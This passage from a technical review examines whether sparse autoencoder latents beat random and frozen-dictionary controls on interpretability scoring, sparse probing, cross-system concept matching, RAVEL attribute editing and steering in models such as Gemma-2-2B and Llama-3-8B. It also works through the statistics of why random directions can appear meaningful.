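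Individual examples are even weaker evidence because researchers hand-pick them. Korznikov and colleagues display three latents, two from a soft-frozen decoder and one from a frozen encoder, all taken from the top scorers among the 200. If random latents had normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.12, about 30% would exceed 0.7 and the best of 200 would typically score about 0.97. A control that mostly fails can therefore still produce a few convincing latents. The same caution applies to hand-picked latents in papers about trained SAEs.

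Korznikov and colleagues did not repeat the comparison over training seeds, and they chose latents at random without pairing them by firing rate. Some of the frozen encoder's latents may therefore score badly because they fire too often, not because their directions are meaningless. Matching each random latent with a trained one that fires equally often would remove that possibility. Still, the result agrees with the lower scores of random directions in the early layers of Pythia-70M and of Chanin's untrained dictionary on Gemma-2-2B.

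The experiments are easier to compare when organized by what determines the firing pattern. Their scores come from different judges and scales, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Study and control | Network | Encoder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, random directions | Trained | Random | Clearly below the SAE in early layers, nearly level in the last |
| Heap and colleagues, random weights | Random | Trained | Overlaps with the trained network on Pythia-6.9B |
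| Heap and colleagues, noise inputs | Trained, but with noise as input | Trained | Near chance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | 0.87 to 0.88, against 0.90 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random, with trained thresholds | At most 0.79 on average, against 0.90 |

Training an encoder to determine when features fire improves their interpretability scores, but an encoder can learn easily described firing patterns even from an untrained network.

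### Why a random projection can look coherent

Some frozen-encoder latents do get good descriptions, even though nothing guided their encoder vectors towards a concept. The main reason is probably that the activations on a given token resemble each other. The activation can be written as x = μ_t + δ, where μ_t is the average activation on token t and δ is the part that depends on context. The projection on a random encoder vector w is then

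$$w\cdot x = w\cdot \mu_t + w\cdot \delta$$

Part of a random latent's pre-activation depends only on the token's identity, so it is the same for every occurrence of that token. With 160 of 73,728 latents active, the average latent fires on 0.22% of tokens. If its pre-activations are normally distributed, the firing threshold is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the average firing is about 3.1 above. If token identity accounts for half of the variance, then on an average firing the token-identity part is about 2.2 of its own standard deviations above its mean. Tokens for which it is at least that high make up only about 1.3% of running text, so a random latent would fire mostly on a small part of the vocabulary.

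A trained network tends to give related words similar activations, so the excerpts that activate a random direction most strongly may by chance include several words for the same kind of thing. An explainer given only the top 15 excerpts will then describe that pattern.

Weaker activations are likely to be more mixed, because a token with a less extreme average can cross the threshold in the right context. If the description fits only the strongest third of the activating excerpts and the judge makes no false positives, the accuracy is (1/3 + 1)/2, or 0.67. This may be roughly what happens to many latents with a frozen encoder. The test that Korznikov and colleagues used includes weaker activations, which probably lowered the frozen encoder's scores compared with a test on top excerpts alone.

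### Stricter tests

A stricter evaluation would replace some of the random non-activating texts with hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the latent. For example, the explainer described the "small" latent from one of Heap and colleagues' randomised networks as responding to adjectives of size and nouns for things described by their size. If one in ten random non-activating texts contains a different size word, a judge that follows this description would score about 0.95. If every non-activating text contains "large", "tiny" or "huge", the same judge would score 0.50. These texts could not serve as negatives for a latent that responds to size in general, because they would activate it.

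For latents that seem to be about meaning, the most useful hard negatives repeat the activating word in a different sense. A latent for religious affiliation should fire on "Christian leaders" but not on "Hans Christian Andersen". The "Christian" latent in the randomised network fires on both. If a latent fires on the word in every text the experimenter can find, that suggests it is a token detector.

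Texts that fall just short of the firing threshold are also hard negatives, but they will lower the scores of most trained latents too, because a concept can fade gradually while the threshold cuts it off at one point. The drop in a trained latent's score is informative only when compared with the drop for a frozen-encoder latent tested in the same way.

To test the full activation range, the experimenter can divide a latent's firings into bands by strength, draw the same number of test texts from each band and report recall for each. The explainer also needs examples from every band, or its description will fit only the strongest firings. If the explanation above is right, recall for a random projection should fall quickly in the bands below the top one. Recall may also fall somewhat for a trained latent, so the comparison again needs a random latent with the same firing rate.

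Token-level baselines test whether a latent responds to more than individual tokens. The experimenter records the latent's average activation on each token in one set of texts and uses these averages to predict its activation in another. This lookup table uses neither context nor a language model. If it predicts the latent's activation as well as the judge does, the description adds nothing to a list of tokens. The table should do almost perfectly on the "papers" and "Stark" latents, but much worse on a latent that fires on a word in only one of its senses. The worse predictions would be evidence that the latent uses context.

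The lookup table can also correct a weakness of token entropy. Capitalised, plural and split-up forms of a word count as different tokens, so a latent that fires on every form of "security" can have fairly high entropy, yet a lookup table would still predict its firing well. A random network can also mix some context into its activations, so the lookup test is more informative when the experimenter applies it to both the trained and random networks and compares how much of the firing pattern remains unpredicted.

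## Sparse probing and retrieval

In sparse probing, researchers look for a latent that detects a concept people have already labelled. This is the reverse of automated interpretability, where researchers start with a latent and look for a concept that describes it. In sparse probing, the label comes from outside the SAE, so no language model has to write or judge a description.

### The probing procedure

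A sparse probe uses only the few latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a typical version, with 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off at 128 tokens. The experimenter averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, picks the one or five latents that differ most on the training texts, fits a logistic regression to them and reports its accuracy on the test texts.

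Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, write the ranking as a score for each latent j:

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0} z_{ij}\right|$$

Here T₁ and T₀ are the training texts with and without the concept, and z_ij is the activation of latent j on text i. The score does not divide by the spread of the latent's activations, so it favours latents with large activations over latents that separate the classes more cleanly. A random latent with a long encoder vector therefore has an unfair advantage, which is another reason to give all random encoder vectors the same length.

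A classifier that uses one latent is a cut-off on a single number. Karvonen and colleagues focus on this case because a person labelling latents would like one latent per concept. They also report results for two and five latents, since a model may spread a concept over several.

### Trained and frozen SAEs compared

The table shows the accuracies that Korznikov and colleagues report for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Each cell gives the top-1 accuracy, then the top-5 accuracy.

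| Version | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 / 0.849 | 0.806 / 0.900 | 0.766 / 0.874 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 / 0.723 | 0.758 / 0.823 | 0.752 / 0.848 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.692 / 0.797 | 0.730 / 0.818 | 0.689 / 0.771 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.669 / 0.768 | 0.709 / 0.829 | 0.709 / 0.779 |
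| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.638 / 0.731 | 0.722 / 0.812 | 0.713 / 0.798 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.609 / 0.682 | 0.638 / 0.791 | 0.681 / 0.763 |

The paper's headline probing result compares the covariance-matched frozen decoder (0.69) with the fully trained SAE (0.72) on layer 12. The 0.029 gap is about equal to the trained SAE's standard deviation across seeds (0.026) and below the evaluation noise that Chanin measured for single scores. On layer 19, the trained SAE leads the soft-frozen decoder by 0.048 and the better frozen decoder by 0.076. On Llama-3-8B, the soft-frozen decoder trails the trained SAE by only 0.014, but every other control trails by at least 0.053.

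The paper's main text describes the top-1 gaps as narrow, between 0.001 and 0.07. Those figures come from single-seed runs at several sparsity levels. In the three-seed averages, the isotropic frozen encoder trails by 0.083 on layer 12 and 0.084 on layer 19, and the JumpReLU version trails by 0.112 on layer 19.

Korznikov and colleagues also found 21 of the 30 top-1 gaps statistically significant. The trained SAE significantly beat the frozen encoder in 11 of 12 comparisons, the frozen decoder in 8 of 12 (including the run that collapsed), and the soft-frozen decoder in only 2 of 6. As expected, the frozen encoder lost most consistently, because its firing patterns are random and a probe never uses the decoder.

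The soft-frozen decoder's scores on layer 12 don't fit this account. This control has a trained encoder and partly learned directions, yet it scores below the fully frozen decoder with both one and five latents. With five, it also scores slightly below the isotropic frozen encoder. On Llama-3-8B, however, the soft-frozen decoder is the best control on both measures. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so relying on any one cell of the table would be unwise.

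#### Five latents instead of one

An SAE might represent a concept with a small group of latents, none of which is a good detector alone. Korznikov and colleagues use the top-5 test to check for this. They report that the best frozen control trails the trained SAE by 3.0% to 7.9%, and they take this as evidence against SAEs learning concepts collectively.

These percentages make the gaps look small because they are shares of total accuracy, and guessing alone gives 0.50. On layer 19, the trained SAE misclassifies 10.0% of texts and the best control misclassifies 17.1%, which is 71% more errors. The best control makes 34% more errors on layer 12 and 21% more on Llama-3-8B. The paper gives no significance tests for top-5 accuracy, but applying the same test to the published means and standard deviations shows that the trained SAE's lead over the best control is significant on both Gemma layers,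 though not on Llama-3-8B. The caption of the paper's top-5 plot is closer to this reading than the main argument is. It describes the gaps as larger and suggests that learned representations are better at combining several features.

Kantamneni and colleagues compare SAE probes with ordinary probes on the raw activations and find no consistent gain from adding SAEs. This comparison tests whether SAEs are useful for probing, but it doesn't show whether their training mattered.

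### Why random latents can classify

With an isotropic frozen encoder, the best single latent classifies correctly 64% to 72% of the time, even though its encoder vector was drawn at random. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance. Only one of the two possible meanings of "by chance" here can produce these scores.

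In the first sense, a latent is unrelated to the concept, but its activation happens to differ between the two classes in the training sample. Suppose a task has 2,000 training texts per class and the latent's average activation per text has standard deviation σ. The difference between the class averages then has a standard error of 0.032σ. The largest of 73,728 such differences would be about 0.14σ, which gives an accuracy of roughly 0.53 on the training texts. Accuracy on new texts would be 0.50, because the difference was specific to the training sample. Chance differences of this kind therefore cannot explain a held-out accuracy of 0.64.

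Selection bias matters more when the sample is small and there is no held-out set. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look for concepts in individual activation coordinates, without an SAE, using 50 example tokens per concept. They score each coordinate by how well its sign separates those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and keep the best. On Gemma 3-4B, the best scores for real concepts average 0.877. For random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile of the best scores is 0.631, which they rightly use as the floor instead of 0.5.

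In the second sense, the luck is in which encoder vector is drawn. Some random vectors happen to align slightly with the difference between the two class averages. A text's projection onto such a vector depends on the text's class, just as much for texts the probe has never seen.

#### A worked example

Suppose that the activations of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that the centres of the two clouds are a distance Δ apart. Take a latent whose unit encoder vector has cosine c with the line between the centres. Along this vector the centres are only cΔ apart, while the spread is still σ. With equal class sizes and a cut-off halfway between the centres, the accuracy is

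$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The best of 73,728 isotropic vectors in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction. If the classes are ten standard deviations apart, the accuracy is Φ(0.09 × 10/2) = Φ(0.45) ≈ 0.67. A probe along the line between the centres would make almost no mistakes. The random latent captures less than a tenth of the separation, but there is so much separation that a tenth is useful.

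Under the same assumptions, dictionary size matters less than the paper's explanation suggests. A single random latent would have an accuracy of about 0.53, the best of 1,000 about 0.63 and the best of 73,728 about 0.67, so most of the gain from choosing the best latent comes from the first thousand. Class separation matters far more. Halving it to five standard deviations would lower the best latent's accuracy to 0.59, and doubling it to 20 would raise it to 0.82.

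The example makes several assumptions that real activations violate:

- **The classes are far apart.** If the best linear probe were right 95% of the time, the classes would be only 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the best random latent would score 0.56. The reported averages probably mix tasks with large separations, such as telling French from English, with harder ones such as sentiment.
- **The clouds are round.** Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the spread along the line between the centres is twice the typical spread, a separation of ten standard deviations along that line is worth twenty to a random latent, and the accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.82. This probably helps the frozen encoder considerably.
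- **The probe sees the full projection.** In an SAE it sees only the part above the firing threshold. At an L0 of 160, an average latent would stay silent on about three quarters of 128-token texts. The latents that the probe selects must therefore fire much more often than average in at least one class.
- **The latents have independent noise.** In the example, the best five latents together would reach a cosine of about 0.19 and an accuracy of 0.83. The isotropic frozen encoder on layer 12 reaches only 0.731 with five, probably because latents chosen for the same concept overlap.

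The calculation applies only to the frozen encoder, because an SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder. For a fully trained SAE, a top-1 accuracy of 0.72 shows that the network's activations separate the classes well, but only part of the 0.22 above guessing depends on the SAE's training. On layer 12, the isotropic frozen encoder achieves 62% of the trained SAE's accuracy above guessing.

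### Matching concepts across symbolic systems

Random latents do much worse when a task depends on the whole code instead of one selected latent. Yang and colleagues provide the clearest case. Their task is to pair equivalent items from different symbolic systems: theorems in different proof assistants, classes in two knowledge graphs, body parts in mouse and human anatomy, program code, table columns and ontology terms in different languages.

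Gemma-2-9B reads each item in its original context, for example a knowledge-graph class together with some of its members. An SAE on layer 20 encodes the activations at the item's own tokens, and averaging these codes gives one sparse vector per item. Each latent f then receives a weight for rarity, borrowed from text search and known as inverse document frequency:

$$\text{idf}_f = \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+\text{df}(f)}\right)$$

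N is the number of items in a reference collection, and df(f) is the number of them on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on every item gets a weight of zero. The method ranks the candidates by the cosine between each candidate's weighted vector and the query's. The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

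#### The rule and the outcome

This method might work with just sparsity and rarity weighting, without any learned latents. To test this, Yang and colleagues repeated the whole method with their random encoder of equal width and similar average L0. They ran this control after their main experiments but wrote down the decision rule first. If the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 rows of results, they would keep their claim that the SAE provides a shared coordinate system. If the random dictionary was within noise on at least 8, they would instead describe their contribution as rarity weighting of sparse codes.

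The trained SAE was significantly ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons. Seven of the 17 come from one code dataset split by programming language, including the only tie, which was for C#. The trained SAE won all ten comparisons outside that dataset. In three biomedical comparisons added to the study later, it led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for a selection of the tasks. "Raw" is the cosine between averaged activations without any dictionary.

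| Task | Raw | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | Trained, unweighted | Trained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Knowledge graphs, NELL to DBpedia | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
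| Ontology terms, Chinese to English | 0.650 | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Diseases, NCIT to DOID | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
| Anatomy, mouse to human | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Program code, average | 0.454 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

Without rarity weighting, the random dictionary beats the trained one on Metamath and on the Chinese, Russian and Arabic ontology terms. The trained code contains a few latents that fire on almost everything. One, automatically described as "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of tokens in ordinary text and, without weighting, is among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches. For the Chinese word for "fee", this latent supplies 53% of the unweighted similarity to the correct answer, "fee for conference", which ranks 40th. With weighting, a latent described as "fees and payment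 structures" supplies 88% of the similarity, and the correct answer ranks first.

The same weighting hardly helps the random dictionary, and on HOL Light it lowers the score from 0.484 to 0.349. Weighting by rarity helps only if rare latents respond to something specific. In a random dictionary, a latent can be rare just because its vector points away from most activations.

#### Why matching separates trained from random

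Top-1 probing helps a random dictionary because it uses thousands of labels to search tens of thousands of latents for the one that best makes a single yes-or-no distinction. Matching uses no labels and computes similarity from all the latents. The correct answer must also score higher than many similar candidates, including 3,297 other human body parts in the anatomy task.

For isotropic encoder vectors with one shared threshold, the expected overlap between the codes of two activations depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. The random code therefore reproduces, with noise, the similarities already in the raw activations. This agrees with the table, where the weighted random dictionary scores below the raw activations in every row. If differences in notation make the activations for two statements of the same theorem dissimilar, their random codes will be dissimilar too.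 A trained SAE can put notation and content into separate latents, so the weighting can suppress notation and keep content.

If this explanation is right, the trained SAE should have its largest lead where raw similarity fails, and it mostly does. Its lead over the weighted random dictionary is about 0.5 on Metamath and HOL Light, whose notation differs greatly from Lean 4's, but only 0.10 on Isabelle, whose notation is similar. Code is the exception, since raw scores are low but the lead is small. Programs often keep their identifiers when translated, and a simple comparison of words does slightly better than the trained SAE on code.

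Beating random latents also doesn't show that a task requires an SAE. Yang and colleagues tried whitening, a linear transformation that equalises the variance of the raw activations in all directions. It matched the trained SAE on both knowledge-graph tasks, scoring 0.989 on NELL to DBpedia and 0.964 on the other. It did far worse on the theorems in Metamath and HOL Light and on the foreign-language terms.

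#### How much the mismatch in firing rates matters

The random dictionary matched the trained one's average L0 but not the spread of its firing rates. This mismatch matters more in retrieval than in probing, because the rarity weights are calculated from how often latents fire and so are badly distributed too.

Results for other trained SAEs suggest that the mismatch does not explain the largest gaps. Yang and colleagues varied L0 from 11 to 276 at the same dictionary size, and the score stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 on HOL Light and between 0.62 and 0.72 on Metamath. A trained SAE with half as many latents also scored 0.89 on HOL Light. Sparser codes and missing latents therefore lower a trained dictionary's score only slightly, although a random dictionary might be more sensitive to them. The biomedical leads of 0.10 to 0.13 are less certain, and a random dictionary with a separate threshold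 for each latent would test them better.

The significance tests resample the queries, so they do not measure variation between random dictionaries, and the paper describes only one random dictionary. With 131,072 vectors, another draw would probably give similar results. Matching never uses the decoder, so an SAE with a trained encoder and a frozen random decoder might do nearly as well as a fully trained one. Yang and colleagues did not include that control.

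## Causal editing and steering

Probing and retrieval use a dictionary's latents without changing the language model. A latent that the model never uses can still predict a concept well, so researchers also change the latent's value, or add its decoder direction to the activations, and see how the output changes.

An intervention can support the claim that a direction does more than a random direction of the same size, and the separate claim that it does what its label says. If a latent labelled "French" makes a model switch to Spanish, it has a large and specific effect that few random directions would match, but its label is wrong. A direction can also do what its label says and still fail to beat random ones. For example, a direction meant to stop a model from repeating phone numbers might do so only by making all the model's output worse, which a random direction could also do.

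### How RAVEL edits an attribute

RAVEL mainly tests the label of a group of latents. In the Paris and Tokyo example, the experimenter encodes both city names and trains a binary mask over the latents to select which values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoded result replaces the activation at the word "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan (cause) but still give French as the city's language (isolation).

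With m as the mask and ⊙ as entry-by-entry multiplication, the edited code and the resulting change in the reconstruction are

$$z' = (1-m)\odot z^{\text{Paris}} + m\odot z^{\text{Tokyo}} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}'-\hat{x} = \sum_j m_j\left(z_j^{\text{Tokyo}}-z_j^{\text{Paris}}\right)d_j$$

The encoder determines the differences in brackets, and the decoder determines the directions they scale. Editing therefore tests both parts of an SAE, unlike probing, which doesn't use the decoder.

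The mask is a third learned component, and training it on labelled examples can produce an edit even from random directions. Suppose 300 latents differ between the two cities by equal amounts, and their decoder directions are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions. About half of them have a positive cosine with the change that would move Paris to Japan, averaging 0.017. If the mask keeps only those 150, their sum has a component of 2.5 along the wanted change and about 12 perpendicular to it. The sum therefore has a cosine of 0.2 with the wanted change, ten times the typical cosine of a single random direction. A real mask has less freedom because it has to work for many pairs of cities, but a random dictionary still benefits from the supervision. A fair comparison therefore trains a new mask for every control and scores it on cities that were not used in training.

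Two useless masks also average about 0.5 across cause and isolation, provided that the SAE reconstructs well enough not to disturb the model. A mask that copies nothing fails on cause and passes on isolation. A mask that copies everything passes on cause but fails on isolation, because the model then treats Paris as Tokyo in every respect. Only an average clearly above 0.5 shows that the latents separate a city's country from its language.

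### Trained and frozen SAEs compared

The table gives the editing scores that Korznikov and colleagues report for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Version | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.533 ± 0.015 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.509 ± 0.010 | 0.519 ± 0.009 |
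| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.492 ± 0.002 | 0.492 ± 0.005 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.562 ± 0.027 | 0.492 ± 0.002 | 0.486 ± 0.004 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.493 ± 0.002 | 0.491 ± 0.005 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.400 ± 0.039 | 0.491 ± 0.002 | 0.482 ± 0.005 |

#### Layer 12

On layer 12, freezing the decoder entirely lowers the score substantially. The isotropic frozen decoder keeps 78% of the trained SAE's score, but only 28% of its margin over 0.5. The isotropic frozen encoder keeps 64% of that margin. A learned decoder seems to matter more for editing than a learned encoder, which might be expected because the test writes decoder directions into the model. The evidence for this ordering is weaker in the JumpReLU SAEs, where the two controls score 0.623 and 0.591.

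The covariance-matched frozen encoder scores 0.400, which is worse than copying nothing. This control explains only 11% of the variance, so the decoded vector loses most of the model's information about Paris, which probably damages the other attributes as well as the country. A low editing score can therefore reflect poor reconstruction. Reporting the cause and isolation scores separately, along with the score of an edit that encodes and decodes Paris without copying anything, would show when this happens.

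The soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must stay within a set angle of their random starting directions, scores about the same as the trained SAE. This estimate is imprecise because with three seeds, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.09 below the trained SAE to 0.11 above it. In single runs at other sparsity levels, the soft-frozen decoder scored as high as 0.78, while the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

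Korznikov and colleagues conclude that editing performance alone "cannot distinguish learned representations from random vector coverage". Their significance tests support this only for the soft-frozen decoder. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in 20 of the 24 comparisons with fully frozen controls, but in none of the six with soft-frozen decoders. Since the soft-frozen directions can turn partway towards a feature, their good scores show that editing can work with imprecise directions. Truly random directions do much worse on this layer.

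#### The other two settings

The results on layer 19 and Llama-3-8B can't show whether the controls edit as well as trained SAEs, because the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there and the controls score 0.48 to 0.52. On Llama-3-8B, the JumpReLU SAE collapsed and so had nothing to edit with, yet it still scored 0.485, only 0.048 below the trained BatchTopK SAE. On layer 19, every fully frozen control of either design scores between 0.491 and 0.494, which looks like the floor for that layer. A trained SAE only 0.02 above that floor leaves little room for a control to score much worse.

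The edit may come too late in these settings. By layer 19 of 26, the model may already have copied the country information to later tokens, so changing the activation at "Paris" would have little effect. Replacing that whole activation with Tokyo's, without using an SAE, would test this. If the model still places Paris in France, no dictionary can produce a good cause score at that layer, so comparing dictionaries there is pointless.

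### Matching a random direction to a single latent

RAVEL lets a mask combine many latents, but most steering claims concern a single latent. The control for these claims is to repeat the same intervention with a random direction or a different latent.

A random-direction control must act at the same layer and on the same tokens as the latent edit. If the latent fires on 3 of 40 tokens, adding a random direction at all 40 disturbs more than ten times as many tokens. The size of the edit should also match at each token, because a control matched only on average could make large edits where the latent is barely active. A random direction has no natural sign, so if the claim covers both amplifying and suppressing a latent, the control should test both adding and subtracting the random direction.

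Other latents can also be poor controls, because most of them are inactive on any given text. Setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing, so a baseline full of inactive latents is very easy to beat. The same-dictionary control that Lee and colleagues used for personal data avoids this problem because it uses only the other latent's direction. Another solution is to choose control latents that fire about as often as the tested latent on the same texts.

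A study that filters its SAE directions should filter its control directions the same way. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with only 16 latents on activation differences, such as those between medical and general answers. They steered with each resulting direction and had language models discard those that were irrelevant, unclear or redundant. In most settings, the remaining directions changed the model's output more consistently than the average difference did. Because a strict filter can make any set of candidates look consistent, they also put randomly chosen activation differences through the same filter. Filtering explained part of the improvement, but in most settings the SAE still produced more relevant and more consistent directions after filtering.

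### A baseline that changed a conclusion

The choice of random direction has already reversed one finding about SAEs. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction to moving it the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions more. SAE errors therefore seemed unusually harmful, as if SAEs left out something to which the model is especially sensitive.

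Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with a baseline that accounts for the covariance of real activations. Most of the apparent excess damage disappeared, and the SAE's errors did about as much damage as the baseline perturbations.

The geometry explains why the baseline matters so much. In the invented example used earlier, ten directions in a 2,304-dimensional space hold half of the variance. An isotropic step puts about 0.4% of its squared length into those ten directions, while a covariance-matched step puts in about half. If the model relies mostly on the directions in which its activations vary, the isotropic step is nearly harmless, and almost any realistic error will look harmful by comparison.

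Newer evidence on steering supports the same conclusion. For four of their interventions on a patient's name, Lee and colleagues ran controls with both isotropic directions and directions from the same dictionary. The table shows the change in the name's average log-probability, with more negative numbers meaning stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Selected latent | Isotropic (3 draws) | Same dictionary (20 draws) | Dictionary directions that beat the selected latent |
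|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

The dictionary directions had a larger average effect than the isotropic directions in all four cases, although the difference was large only in layer 8 of Llama and negligible in layer 16. On this evidence, isotropic directions are the easier control to beat. A latent's failure to beat them can still be informative, as in the Gemma case, where the selected latent did worse than both controls.

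### Suppressing personal data

The full study covers 36 cases across three models, three layers per model and four kinds of personal data. The selected latent succeeded in 17 cases when success required only that the log-probability of the private text fall by at least 0.3. Lee and colleagues then added a second measure, which takes the base-2 logarithm of each private token's rank among the model's candidates and sums the results. If a token drops from first place to eighth, the sum rises by 3. A case passed the full test if the log-probability fell by at least 0.3, the rank measure rose by at least 1, and both effects were at least five times as large as those of isotropic directions.

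Only one case passed, the patient's name in layer 16 of Llama. Lowering the required ratio from five to two admits just two more cases, so the failures don't depend much on the exact threshold.

The ratio is a poor summary of the successful case. The selected latent's effect on log-probability was about 1,995 times the isotropic effect, mainly because the isotropic effect was almost zero, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. The raw effects describe the result better: the selected latent lowered log-probability by 1.06, while the isotropic directions barely changed it. The comparison with the 20 dictionary directions is stronger evidence than the isotropic one, which used only three draws per case.

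In layer 20 of Gemma, random isotropic directions suppressed all four kinds of data more than the selected latent did. For names, this held for all 50 test patients. The latent had been the best candidate on separate texts, so its failure to beat random directions suggests that most changes of that size to this layer's activations disrupt the output.

Tests of general ability support this reading. Lee and colleagues ran three question-answering benchmarks before and after three of the interventions. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in the successful Llama case but fell by 12 to 34 points in the Gemma case and in layer 18 of Qwen. A model that can no longer answer medical questions will also reproduce fewer names, and log-probability alone can't separate the two effects.

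A follow-up experiment chose candidate latents by how often they fired just before the private text, instead of by log-probability. It set each latent to zero at that one token and compared the result with removing a random direction of the same size. Lee and colleagues report that 146 of 150 candidates were indistinguishable from random, but the criterion is a lenient one. They first measured the total effect, which is how much more likely the private text becomes when the model has already seen it earlier in the prompt. For each latent, they then calculated how much of that effect remained after the intervention:

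$$\text{remaining effect} = \text{total effect} - \text{drop caused by the intervention}$$

A latent counted as indistinguishable if its remaining effect was between half and twice the random direction's. If the random direction does nothing, a latent could remove 40% of the total effect and still fall inside that range. The experiment therefore shows that hardly any single latent accounts for most of the effect. Comparing the drops in effect directly would be much more sensitive.

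### Steering an assistant's persona

Log-probability summarizes an intervention's effect in one number. When the claim is about style or character, someone has to read the steered texts, and even random directions can produce changes that are surprisingly easy to describe.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, represents its default assistant, the characters it plays and the characters in its stories. They used released SAEs at layers 9, 17 and 22, and selected latents that fired consistently at certain tokens and distinguished between these settings. They steered with each latent at plus and minus twice its peak activation, generating three texts per sign for each of 12 prompts. This gave 72 texts per latent, in six groups of 12, one for each combination of prompt type (assistant, role-play or story) and sign. A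 language model compared the steered texts with unsteered ones and described the changes. The researchers kept a latent in the study if the described effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups.

As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 isotropic directions per layer, scaled to peak activations drawn from those of the selected latents. At layer 9, 36 of the 50 passed the same gate, as did 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. A strong push in a random direction can thus produce an effect that a judge can describe and find again. Some random directions received neat labels, such as "melancholic" or "simplification".

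The random directions did much worse when the effect had to be consistent in at least four of the six groups.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed the gate | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Of these, no consistent effect | 69% | 77% | 85% |
| Selected latents with no consistent effect | 26% | 26% | 21% |

Of the 50 random directions, including those that failed the gate, only about 11, 7 and 3 had a consistent effect. The selected latents clearly have more effect than isotropic perturbations of a similar size.

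The comparison can't show how much of this advantage comes from the SAE having learned good directions, because the selected latents were also chosen using several filters on when they fire. Random directions have no firing pattern to filter. The comparison lacks a control that steers with unfiltered latents from the same dictionary at the same strength. That control would show whether the consistency comes from learned directions in general or only from the few latents that passed the filters.

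The control also supports some of the study's conclusions much better than others. At layer 9, a quarter of the selected latents made the text more vivid and literary. None of the 36 random directions did, although about nine would be expected to if the true rates were equal. Latents that made characters behave like the assistant were much rarer: 8 of 108 at layer 9, 5 of 225 at layer 17 and 2 of 196 at layer 22. No random direction had this effect, but at the two deeper layers fewer than one would be expected to, even if random directions were as effective as the latents. It would take several hundred random directions to make a result of zero informative at those layers.

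For 11 of the literary latents, Danilov and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the activations along an axis from the assistant to the role-played characters. Adding a direction that points along the axis shifts the activations that way even without any further computation by the model. To remove this contribution, they steered with 40 random latents from the SAE, fitted a line that predicts the shift from a direction's cosine with the axis, and subtracted the prediction. This is a good way to compare directions at different angles to the axis.

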